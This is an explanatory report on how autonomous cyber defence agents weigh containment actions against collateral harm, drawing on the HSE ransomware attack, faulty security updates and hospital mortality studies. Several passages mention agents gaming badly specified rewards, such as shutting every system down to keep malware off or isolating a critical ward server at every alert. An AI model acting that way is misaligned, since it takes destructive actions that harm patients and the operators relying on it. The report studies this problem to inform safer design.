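# Proportionality, reversibility and restraint in autonomous cyber defence agents

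## What is an autonomous defensive agent, and what can it do to a network?

An autonomous defensive agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses and carries out actions against intruders, with or without a person's approval for each one. Most security software mainly raises alerts and leaves the response to staff. A defensive agent can also cut a machine off from the network, lock an account or stop a running program. A joint report by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a working definition that requires such systems to take "safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" without direct human tasking. Proportionality is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because cutting off a machine that an intruder controls in a hospital may also cut off the nurses who use it, and the agent rarely has conclusive evidence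 that there is an intruder.

### The course of an intrusion

The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), followed a common pattern and has an unusually full public record. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, gives the dates.

On 16 March the attackers sent a phishing email with an Excel file attached. Two days later an employee opened the file, which infected one workstation. On 23 March the attackers added a persistence mechanism to keep their access after a reboot. On 31 March the workstation's antivirus program detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use. Cobalt Strike lets an operator control a machine remotely, and Mimikatz extracts passwords and other login secrets from a Windows computer's memory. The antivirus was in monitor mode, so it recorded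 the commands but did not block them.

Stolen credentials (passwords, or the digital tokens that stand in for them) are more useful to an intruder than the first machine, because they let him log in elsewhere as if he were staff. Security staff call this spread from one system to another lateral movement. Investigators found no significant activity until 7 May, when the attackers began to use highly privileged accounts, the kind that administrators hold, and reached the HSE's servers. Over the next five days they got into seven hospitals. On 12 and 13 May they opened files, packed them into archives and visited file-sharing sites, and the review concluded that they took data out. At about one in the morning on 14 May they ran Conti, a ransomware program that encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key.

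A defender could have stepped in at any of these points, but the disruption from doing so rose steeply with time. On 31 March, as far as the investigators could tell, the intruder held one office workstation, and isolating it would have left one employee without a computer. By 12 May one hospital was resetting the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changing its firewall to keep the attackers out. The next day the Department of Health put new detection and response software on most of its machines, which blocked Conti almost everywhere it ran. Both organisations largely escaped damage. The HSE acted after the encryption had started, when it could contain the attack only by disconnecting the national health network and switching off every system, including the ones clinicians needed.

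Attackers vary more in how they get into a network than in what they do afterwards. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of intrusions in 2025, through voice calls in 11% and through email phishing in only 6%.

### The actions and what they interrupt

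Containment is any action that stops an intruder from going further. A "host" is any computer on the network. The main actions a defensive agent can take are listed below, though the last is more recovery than containment.

| Action | What the agent does | What the intruder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a host | Cuts the machine off from the network but leaves it switched on | Remote control of it, and the route from it to other machines |
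| Revoking a credential | Cancels a password, key or login token | Access that depends on that secret |
| Resetting an account | Forces a new password and ends open sessions, or disables the account until its owner is back in control | The use of a stolen identity on every machine the account can reach |
| Killing a process | Stops one running program | The malicious program, until something restarts it |
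| Blocking a domain | Refuses connections to a named internet address | Contact with a control server, and some routes for stolen data |
| Rebuilding a machine | Wipes it and reinstalls from a clean copy | Persistence mechanisms and anything else hidden on the disk |

Each of these actions denies something that legitimate users may also need. For example, isolating a server to block an intruder also cuts off the pharmacy that uses it. Harm of this kind to legitimate users, services or people is called collateral damage. It can include physical effects when the machine is part of operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps, turbines and building systems.

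The breadth of an action is partly a design choice. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security product, can isolate a device by blocking most traffic while keeping the connection to security services open, and the isolation expires after a set time. It can also block a suspect user on the devices that Defender protects while leaving the account active in the organisation's directory. Actions differ considerably in the effects that remain after someone lifts them.

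### Alerts, false alarms and missed attacks

An agent acts on alerts, and an alert means only that something resembles an attack. An administrator who copies a large folder at midnight looks much like a thief doing the same. An alert raised when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, or false positive, and an attack that raises no alert is a miss, or false negative. Developers can usually reduce one type of error by changing the detector's alert threshold, but this increases the other. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards body NIST, recommends tuning detection to reduce both errors to "acceptable levels", though what is acceptable depends on the machine.

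Suppose an agent receives an alert about a hospital server that clinicians depend on. On an arbitrary scale, isolating the server causes the ward 60 units of harm, and an attack that nobody stops causes 100. If the alert is false and the agent isolates the server, the ward suffers those 60 units for no benefit. This is a false containment, which means containing a host, account or process that no intruder had compromised. If the alert is real, isolating the server still causes 60 units of harm, so it reduces the harm by at most 40 compared with doing nothing.

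Vendors tend to publish figures for only one side of this comparison. Microsoft reports a confidence level of 99% or higher for Defender's automatic containment. Confidence here means precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real attacks. That is a demanding standard for a product that acts alone, but precision does not count missed attacks, and it gives a wrongly isolated laptop the same weight as a wrongly isolated ward server.

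The defender also sees only part of the network. CSET notes that observations on a network may be missing, mistaken or planted by the attacker, unlike in chess and Go, where players can see the whole board. Kutscher describes espionage groups that settle on routers and remote-access appliances, which typically cannot run the monitoring software that laptops do. Intruders using one tool for this stayed for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy keeps logs for 90 days, so the record of how they got in was gone before anyone looked. People also misread what they do see. On 13 May 2021, HSE staff investigated suspicious traffic between their servers and a hospital and concluded that it came from the hospital, when it was coming from their own servers.

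### Playbooks, learned policies and language models

The oldest kind of automated defender follows a playbook, a list of rules that people wrote in advance, such as isolating any machine that shows signs of ransomware. Playbooks are fast, and staff can read and audit them. But they work badly in situations their writers did not foresee, and a rule applies equally to the ward server and a spare laptop unless someone wrote an exception.

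Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with trial and error. Developers build a simulated network and a reward function, which scores what happens, for example by subtracting points for each infected machine. The agent tries actions over many simulated attacks, and a training program adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, which gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, for each set of observations. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

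An agent's behaviour therefore depends on what its reward measures. CSET gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems and which achieves it by turning them all off. Similarly, if the reward subtracts 100 when the ward server is encrypted but nothing when the ward loses access to its records, the agent will learn to isolate the server at every alert and will score highly for doing so.

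The simulations have been small. The second CAGE challenge, a public competition for defensive agents, simulated a network of thirteen computers with 158 possible defensive actions, and the winning agent chose from only 36 of them. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) find that reinforcement-learning agents are good at making tactical choices under time pressure, such as picking a containment action, but weak when the network is unfamiliar or the decision needs context.

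Language-model agents read logs and alerts as text, draw on general security knowledge from their training, and call software tools to carry out their decisions. Such an agent can recognise that a server's name suggests a hospital ward. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a defender built purely on a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning agent submitted to the second CAGE challenge, without retraining for the task. The challenge's network of thirteen simulated computers is much simpler than a hospital's, but the result suggests that general knowledge can replace a lot of practice.

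*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) identifies two failings in these agents: hallucination, where a response looks plausible but does not fit the incident, and context loss, where the model loses track of earlier findings as new ones accumulate. A hallucinated containment action can take a working machine offline, rather than only misinform a reader as a chatbot's hallucination would. As a remedy, the paper borrows from reinforcement learning. It trains the model on past incidents paired with response plans, then has the model generate several candidate actions instead of one.

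Real products mix these kinds. Microsoft lists decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the components that decide when Defender acts. Using its own broad definition, CSET's study found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Narrower systems are now on sale. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one, an AI agent that contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself.

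### An early design and its warning

The best-known blueprint for such an agent came from a NATO military research group. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) reports the group's work, which imagined a vehicle, ship or drone with malware already aboard, its radio jammed and no security expert within reach. The agent has five functions. It senses its surroundings and works out what state they are in; plans and selects actions; collaborates and negotiates with other agents or a command centre when it can reach them; executes the plan while monitoring the effects; and learns from the outcome. Two of these functions allow for caution. The action selector can remove parts of a plan or add precautionary steps, and the execution function can adjust the plan if the effects look wrong.

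The group did not think this would be enough. It warned that the agent might "break" the friendly computer it was defending, disable important software or corrupt data, and said commanders had to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) repeats the warning for civilian systems, with "losses" in place of death, and concedes that the balancing is "a not fully comforting answer". He also advises people to shape the agent's goals and rules beforehand and stay out of its fast decisions.

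That advice depends heavily on the battlefield premise, since a drone with a jammed radio can't consult anyone. A hospital usually has a telephone and someone on call, so the case for letting the agent act without consulting anyone there rests mostly on speed.

### Why speed pushes defenders towards autonomy

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. For criminal groups, the average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs an hour to reach an alert will often be too late to contain the intruder by isolating just one machine. Some criminal groups break into networks and then hand access to other groups that do the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025,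 because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

Attackers are automating as well. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that defenders must now react to attacks that move as fast as a language model produces text. They cite a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which attackers used the company's Claude model to direct intrusions into several networks with little human involvement.

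This is a strong case for automatic containment after an attack has been detected, but a weaker one before then. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days to do so. A one-second response doesn't help until a detector fires. At the HSE, by contrast, antivirus raised the alarm 44 days before the encryption, so even a slow response would have been in time. Software that acts on strong alerts nobody has read may be as useful against neglect as against fast attacks.

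### Proportionality, reversibility and restraint

An action is proportionate when the harm it can reasonably be expected to prevent justifies the damage it does. That depends on how likely the attack is and on asset criticality, meaning how much harm follows if a given machine or account stops working. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can restore the state that existed before the action, including who can do that, how fast, and what stays broken afterwards. NIST's guidance for human responders already lists asset criticality and recoverability among the factors for ranking incidents, and suggests considering how long a containment measure will stay in place, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent fix.

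Restraint means not taking harmful actions that the evidence does not justify, and still acting when the evidence does justify it. Without the second condition, an agent that never acts would count as perfectly restrained. An agent can also escalate by passing the decision to a person instead of acting or holding back.

Practitioners disagree about whether automated action or delay is the greater danger. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one member of a security team called automated actions too risky. Another, who worried more about acting late, said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. That is probably right for an office worker's email, but a doctor on a night shift cannot wait until the next day.

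But deciding to wait can also harm people. On 10 May 2021, one of the Irish hospitals asked its security provider whether to worry about Cobalt Strike alerts on its systems. The provider replied that the antivirus had dealt with the threat and the risk was low, but the antivirus had failed to quarantine the files. The hospital did not investigate, and four days later the attackers ran their ransomware there.

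## How much harm has come from defensive measures, compared with attacks?

The best evidence of deaths comes from a study of US patients who were in hospital when ransomware struck. Defensive software has disrupted more hospitals in one day than ransomware is known to have hit in six years, though mostly for hours rather than weeks. Tighter security after data breaches may also slow the treatment of heart attacks, but this finding is contested. These figures are hard to compare because a hospital under attack usually switches off many of the systems that the attacker is trying to disable, and the studies attribute the disruption from both to the attack.

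The defensive cases also differ in how much they resemble a decision that an agent might make.

| Case | What caused the disruption | Was there an intruder? |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee update, 2010 | Antivirus software automatically quarantined a healthy Windows file | No |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | A programming error crashed the computers, with no containment involved | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Employees deliberately shut the pipeline | Yes |
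| US hospitals after data breaches, 2012–2016 | Possibly new login and access rules | Sometimes, since lost laptops and staff snooping also count as breaches |

### Two faulty updates

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers virus definitions that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, as a virus, and its software quarantined the file. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) describes machines that rebooted continuously and lost network access. McAfee said 0.5% of its corporate customers were affected, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*.

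Of the four cases, this is the closest to a false containment by an autonomous agent, because the detector was wrong and the software acted without asking anyone. It was worse than one mistaken isolation because every copy had the same faulty definition, so they all made the same error together. The action also knocked the affected machines off the network, so McAfee's central management tool, which had apparently helped spread the bad file, could not undo the damage, according to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*.

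On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a defective update to Falcon, its program for monitoring and protecting computers, and Windows machines that installed it crashed. The outage was a software fault rather than a decision to contain a threat, so it offers little guidance on how an agent should weigh evidence. But it does show what hospitals lose when a security product takes down many machines at once, and researchers happened to be taking measurements at the time.

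In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks from outside hospitals' networks. It probed hospitals' public internet addresses in three-hour rounds and flagged an outage when the number that answered differed from the norm by at least two standard deviations. It also queried the interfaces through which Epic, a widely used patient records system, exchanges data. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed disruptions immediately after CrowdStrike's update. The Epic interfaces had averaged six outages a day over the previous two weeks, and there were 128 on the day of the update.

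Four of the researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 affected services did. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, access to scans and portals where staff read patient records. Another 631 were unrelated to care or could not be identified. Of the disruptions timed using the address scans, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours. Recovery could be slow because staff had to repair each computer by hand.

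This method measures whether services visible from the internet went down, which doesn't show how patients were affected. A hospital may have kept its wards running normally while its public portal was down, or lost ward computers that the method couldn't detect. The study has no count of deaths or injuries to compare with the figures for ransomware.

### A deliberate shutdown, and tighter security afterwards

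The shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, is a clear case of deliberate containment causing large public harm. On 7 May 2021, after ransomware hit the company's business computers, employees shut the whole pipeline in case the attack spread to the operational technology that runs it. The fuel stopped because of this shutdown rather than the encryption. Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reports that the episode affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply, with higher petrol prices and shortages at filling stations.

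Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that the shutdown was "absolutely the right decision" and that employees had done what they were trained to do, according to Naylor Network's *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*. But he would not speculate about what would have happened without it, according to PubKGroup's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends shutdown and ransom payment in congressional hearing*. The harm the shutdown caused is thus fairly well known, but how much it prevented is not. It may have prevented a longer stoppage or physical damage if the ransomware could have reached the pipeline's controls, but it prevented very little if the two networks were well separated. An agent in the same position would have needed to know how well separated they were, which the company could have established before any attack.

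Attackers can do what Colonial feared. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The outage lasted several hours, whereas Colonial's own shutdown lasted days. This doesn't show that Colonial overreacted, because Ukraine's operators could go back to switching by hand.

Security measures may also do harm more slowly. In *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) used data from 3,025 US hospitals for 2012 to 2016 to compare changes at breached hospitals with changes at other hospitals over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). In the three years after a breach, the time from arrival to an electrocardiogram (a heart trace) rose by as much as 2.7 minutes, and the share of heart-attack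 patients who died within 30 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. Under medical guidelines, a patient who arrives with chest pain should have an electrocardiogram within ten minutes.

The proposed explanation is that longer passwords, extra authentication steps and faster automatic logouts delay clinicians. If so, the result is relevant to how an agent treats accounts. Forcing a doctor to log in again may delay urgent care by minutes, even though it seems minor compared with isolating a server. In Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019), Johnson suggests a "break glass" function to give clinicians quick access to information in an emergency.

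However, the researchers never observed what the hospitals changed. Johnson infers that remediation was responsible because care kept getting worse for about three years, long after the breach itself. This argument is weaker for mortality. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?*, Choi and Johnson (2019) point out that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, publishes these death rates as 36-month moving averages, so one bad year would affect three years of figures. They expected the real effect to fade sooner, possibly in less than two years.

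The earlier version also found that mortality rose by a similar amount whatever the type or size of the breach. Only 23 of its 264 breaches (8.7%) were hacking or IT incidents, and most of the rest involved loss, theft or unauthorised access. A lost laptop is unlikely to slow an emergency department, so this is evidence against the breach itself being the cause. Remediation could explain the pattern, but so could some hospitals becoming careless with both data and patients. Carelessness is somewhat less likely because breached and unbreached hospitals had similar trends before the breaches, and adjusting for measures of patient safety did not change the result. But breached hospitals had nearly twice as many beds as the others (470 against 250), and the method cannot rule out a decline in management that began at about the time of the breach.

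### Deaths and delays during ransomware attacks

The evidence on ransomware comes from a study with a stronger design. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a database of attacks on US hospitals to Medicare claims. The database covers 2016 to 2021 and, according to an earlier working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), includes 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

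The study focuses on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, since the hospital could not have changed whom it admitted in response. It compares them with patients the same hospital discharged in the preceding five weeks. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the study makes the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracts the difference it finds there.

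In-hospital mortality at the attacked hospitals rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to matched hospitals in the same state, and by 1.40 points relative to hospitals that were attacked later. Average mortality in the sample was just under 4%, so these are relative increases of 34–38%. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

The estimates are fairly imprecise. The first has a standard error of 0.44 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. When Neprash and colleagues leave out the two largest attacks, the estimate falls only to 1.15 points, but it is significant only at the 10% level. Attacked hospitals also differed from their controls to begin with. Their in-hospital mortality in 2019 was 3.1%, against 2.7% at the matched hospitals, and *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced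 a ransomware attack* found that they were larger and more likely to provide trauma care. The design accounts for stable differences like these, but it assumes that the timing of attacks is unrelated to patients' prospects. None of the characteristics the researchers tested, including recent mortality, predicted when an attack came.

The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the additional deaths in hospital may be deaths that would otherwise have happened a few weeks later.

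Attacks on hospitals also affect other hospitals nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments in San Diego during a month in 2021 when ransomware disrupted four nearby hospitals. Compared with the previous four weeks, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait for a treatment area rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but stroke patients did not wait longer for a brain scan (the median was 19 minutes before and 18 during), so the departments seem to have protected their most urgent cases. The study had no comparison region, so some of the increase could have had other causes.

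*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a more alarming figure from Pham and colleagues, who studied cardiac arrests outside hospital. They found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one under attack. Such percentages can depend on very few people. For example, one survivor among 22 patients would be 4.5%. Neprash and colleagues analysed well over a million admissions and found no detectable rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. Both results could be right if the harm falls on rare emergencies where minutes matter, but a handful of cardiac arrests is too few to establish that.

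The review by Straw and colleagues is more useful for showing how harm happens than how often. Of the 316 harms it lists, 184 come from Reddit posts, and 40 of its 59 published studies are qualitative. Staff describe failed paging and door-access systems that kept them from patients in emergencies. The review also cites a 2024 attack on the British pathology provider Synnovis, with 170 reported incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

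Shorter attacks appear to do less harm. WannaCry, ransomware that infected parts of Britain's National Health Service in 2017, was active for less than a day. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no significant change in total activity across the service. Dameff and colleagues note that the analysis found no difference in mortality either. But *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. The attack seems too short to explain a difference that large. More likely, hospitals with older equipment or tighter budgets were both easier to infect and worse at keeping patients alive.

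### Separating the attack from the response

None of the ransomware studies separates the harm the attacker did from the harm done by shutting systems down. When Brno University Hospital in the Czech Republic found ransomware in early 2020, it disconnected all its networks and then had to shut down every computer, according to *Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19*. The hospital postponed operations, but nobody can say how many it would have postponed if it had left more systems running. The Irish health service's decision to switch everything off in 2021 raises the same problem.

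Neprash and colleagues start counting on the day a hospital discovers an attack, so their 34–38% figure includes the effects of the encryption, the hospital's own shutdown and the repairs. Clinicians who lose access to their records are in much the same position whether an attacker encrypted the server or a defender unplugged it. Because containment causes part of the measured harm, the figure can't be used directly as the harm from an unstopped attack in a calculation like the one for the ward server.

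The main difference may be how long the loss lasts. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, puts the average disruption at upwards of 24 days when an attack forces a hospital onto backup procedures. For CrowdStrike, the median downtime on the Epic interfaces was about five hours. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale:

- If all 163 hospitals in the ransomware database had been down for 24 days, the total would be about 3,900 hospital-days over six years.
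- The 759 hospitals that CrowdStrike disrupted, at five hours each, come to about 160 hospital-days. Slow recoveries could raise that to several hundred.

Six years of ransomware may have caused about ten times as much downtime at US hospitals as one bad update. This ratio is probably too high, since many attacks cause limited disruption and Tully and colleagues could observe only some hospitals. It still suggests that briefly containing an attack can be very worthwhile if it prevents a long outage, even when containment takes down the same systems.

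Measured by deaths, though, defensive measures appear to have done more harm than ransomware, if the breach study is right. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30-day mortality rates, study finds* reports that 311 of the hospitals studied had been breached. If those hospitals treated a tenth of the roughly 556,000 heart-attack patients whom US hospitals discharge each year, a rise in mortality of 0.36 percentage points would mean about 200 extra deaths in a year when all of them felt the full effect. Neprash and colleagues attribute between 69 and 76 deaths to ransomware over six years, though they count only patients in traditional Medicare. The breach study never observed the hospitals' login rules, so concluding that those rules killed more people than ransomware would require better evidence. But even if the true effect is a tenth as large, the harm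 from routine friction would belong in the same calculation as the harm from dramatic outages.

None of these outages involved an AI agent that chose its own containment action, so they apply to such agents only by analogy. The lack of a measured case is weak evidence that the agents are safe. Tully and colleagues know of no US body, public or commercial, that can track the state of hospitals' systems in near-real time, and some staff quoted by Straw and colleagues said they had been discouraged from reporting problems during attacks. If an agent wrongly isolated one ward server for an afternoon, the hospital might well be the only organisation that knew.

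## When is a defensive action worth the damage it does?

To minimise expected harm, an agent should isolate a host when the probability that an intruder controls it exceeds the damage from isolating it divided by the loss that isolation would prevent. In a hospital, this threshold can be very low for an office laptop but has to be high for a ward server. The rule depends on figures that few organisations have, and it requires measuring patients' safety and the hospital's money in the same unit.

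### The threshold rule

Let D be the damage from isolating a host, L the loss from an attack that nobody stops, and p the probability that the host is compromised. Isolating the host does damage D whether or not there is an intruder. Leaving it connected leads to a loss of L if there is an intruder and no loss otherwise, so the average loss is pL. Isolation is better when D is less than pL, that is, when p is greater than D/L.

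Suppose L is 100 units for any machine, because an intruder on one can move to others. If isolating an office laptop does 1 unit of damage and isolating the ward server does 60, their thresholds are 1% and 60%.

The quality of the detector affects how quickly the agent's estimate of p reaches the threshold, but not the threshold itself. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) illustrates this with figures from a study of MGM Resorts, a casino operator. It uses a containment cost of $15 million, an expected loss of $92.58 million and a 0.739 probability of successful exploitation. The threshold is 21.9%, which is the containment cost divided by the product of the other two figures. In the paper's example, the estimated probability of an attack passed this threshold after 58 seconds.

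Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who isn't. For isolation, B is L − D and H is D, so the threshold is D/L.

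A similar formula is easy to misuse. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calculates the threshold by dividing the cost of a false positive by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. This agrees with D/L only if the cost of a false negative is the net amount containment would have saved, which is 40 for the ward server. If a developer enters the full loss of 100 instead, the threshold falls from 60% to 37.5% and the agent will isolate the ward server too readily. The same mistake barely changes the laptop's threshold, so tests on ordinary machines would probably not reveal it.

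The rule also assumes that isolation stops the whole loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the effectiveness of treatment in one version of their formula. The equivalent here is to divide D by the part of L that isolation would prevent. If the intruder has already copied some of the data and isolation would prevent only 80 of the 100 units, the server's threshold rises to 75%. If it would prevent only 50, isolating the server isn't worthwhile even when the agent is certain of an attack.

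### How likely is an attack, given an alert?

Even after a good detector raises an alert, the probability p that the host is compromised is often low. Suppose that one host in 1,000 is compromised, and that a detector catches 99% of compromised hosts and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 hosts, the 100 compromised ones produce 99 alerts and the 99,900 clean ones produce 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, or about 9%. That probability is high enough to justify isolating the laptop, but far too low to justify isolating the ward server.

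Overlooking how rare attacks are is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small site that logs a million events a day, of which about 20 belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be real. An agent guarding the ward server would act on the first detector's alarms but not on the second's. Axelsson assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but his main conclusion, that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness far more than missed attacks do, holds whenever intrusions are rare.

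The same is true of the example above. Perfect detection would raise the 9% only to 9.1%. Reaching the server's 60% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.07%.

Context can help more than a better detector. If staff already know that an intruder is in the network and has reached one host in ten, the same alert has about a 92% chance of being correct. A second alert from an equally good detector would raise the original 9% chance to about 91% if the two detectors' errors are independent. Often they aren't. For example, a scheduled bulk copy may set off both a detector that watches for renamed files and one that watches for heavy disk use.

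Agents built on language models often report a confidence level, which developers may want to use as p. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this kind of setup in a simulation with 73 attacks. The agent isolated anything that the model judged malicious with high enough confidence. At a cutoff of 0.95, it took 14 containment actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. About 91% were therefore right, although the stated confidence was always at least 95%. That gap is small and matters only for hosts whose threshold is close to the agent's estimate.

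The larger problem was missed attacks. With a cutoff of 0.8, the agent contained 17 attacks, compared with 32 when a person reviewed every alert, partly because the model had classified some real attacks as benign. When the agent did act, it was faster, with a median of 8.9 minutes compared with 28.7 under human review.

### When the agent doesn't know what a machine does

So far D has been known, but an agent often has to guess it. Suppose a host looks like an office laptop, and isolating a laptop does 1 unit of damage. But there is a 2% chance that the host controls something like a hospital's drug-dispensing system, whose loss would do 1,000 units of damage. The expected damage from isolating the host is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 21 units.

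| Host | Expected damage from isolation | Threshold | Isolate after a 9% alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known office laptop | 1 | 1% | Yes |
| Laptop-like host, 2% chance of being critical | 21 | 21% | No |
| Ward server | 60 | 60% | No |

Even a small chance that a host is critical can change whether isolating it is justified. The 9% alert justifies isolating a host that looks like a laptop only if the chance that the host is critical is below about 0.8%.

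An attack on a critical device would also do more damage, so L should rise along with D. A higher L lowers the threshold. But for a 9% alert to justify isolation, an attack on the hidden device would have to do about 6,700 units of damage, nearly seven times as much as isolating it would. An attack could do that much damage if the intruder could use the device to injure people. It is less likely to when the main risk is that the device stops working, since isolation may stop it too.

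In this example, an agent that doesn't know what the machine does should leave it connected. An agent that could look this up would isolate the 98% of such hosts that are laptops, saving about 8 units per alert on average. That saving will often justify querying an inventory or calling someone who knows the machine.

Inventories are often incomplete. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that employees forget old systems and one-off installations, as happened with web software at the credit-reporting company Equifax. It recommends automated discovery to build an authoritative record. An agent can also supplement a poor record with what it observes. For example, a machine listed as a laptop is probably a server if forty other machines contact it every minute, day and night.

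The worst way to handle missing information about a machine is to count it as zero. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme for scoring how critical assets are, in which one scale gives data of unknown sensitivity 0.0 and data of low sensitivity 0.25. An agent that used this score to measure D would be least careful with the machines it knew least about. Treating every unknown machine as critical would also be a mistake, because intruders could then hide on any unlisted machine. The agent can avoid both errors by using an expected value based on what similar unlisted machines turned out to be.

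An agent with an accurate inventory may still lack information it needs to judge whether an attack is under way. *SecODD* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that detects mass file-renaming on a critical server and isolates it, although the renaming was part of an approved migration. The agent knew the server was critical but had no access to the schedule of planned changes, so it overestimated the probability of an attack. *SecODD* recommends reducing the agent's authority whenever the schedule is unavailable, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical machine.

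### Waiting for more evidence

The D/L rule assumes that the agent must decide immediately. Usually it can also watch for a few minutes, though an attacker may use that time to get further.

Suppose a suspected attack is real with probability p, waiting fifteen minutes would settle whether it is, and a real attacker would do c units of damage in that time. Isolating now does D units of damage. Waiting, and then isolating only if the attack is real, does p(D + c) units of damage on average. Isolating now is therefore better when p exceeds D/(D + c).

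If c is 20, the ward server's threshold rises from 60% to 75%, and the laptop's from 1% to about 5%. After an alert that puts the probability of an attack at 9%, the agent should isolate the laptop at once but keep watching the server. Waiting is less worthwhile against a faster attacker. If c were 40, the server's threshold would be back at 60%, because by the time the agent was certain, isolation would do as much damage as it could still prevent. Real evidence is rarely conclusive, so waiting will usually be worth less than this calculation implies.

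Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to take an action that has a downside, based on observations of a process. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, applied it to a network that serves clients through a public gateway. At each 30-second step, the defender sees the number of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and either continues or "stops", which means taking a defensive action. It can't see whether an intrusion has begun, so it estimates the probability that one has, called its belief, and updates it with Bayes' rule. The reward function gives the defender a point for each step of service, subtracts points while an intrusion continues, and adds a bonus for stopping one.

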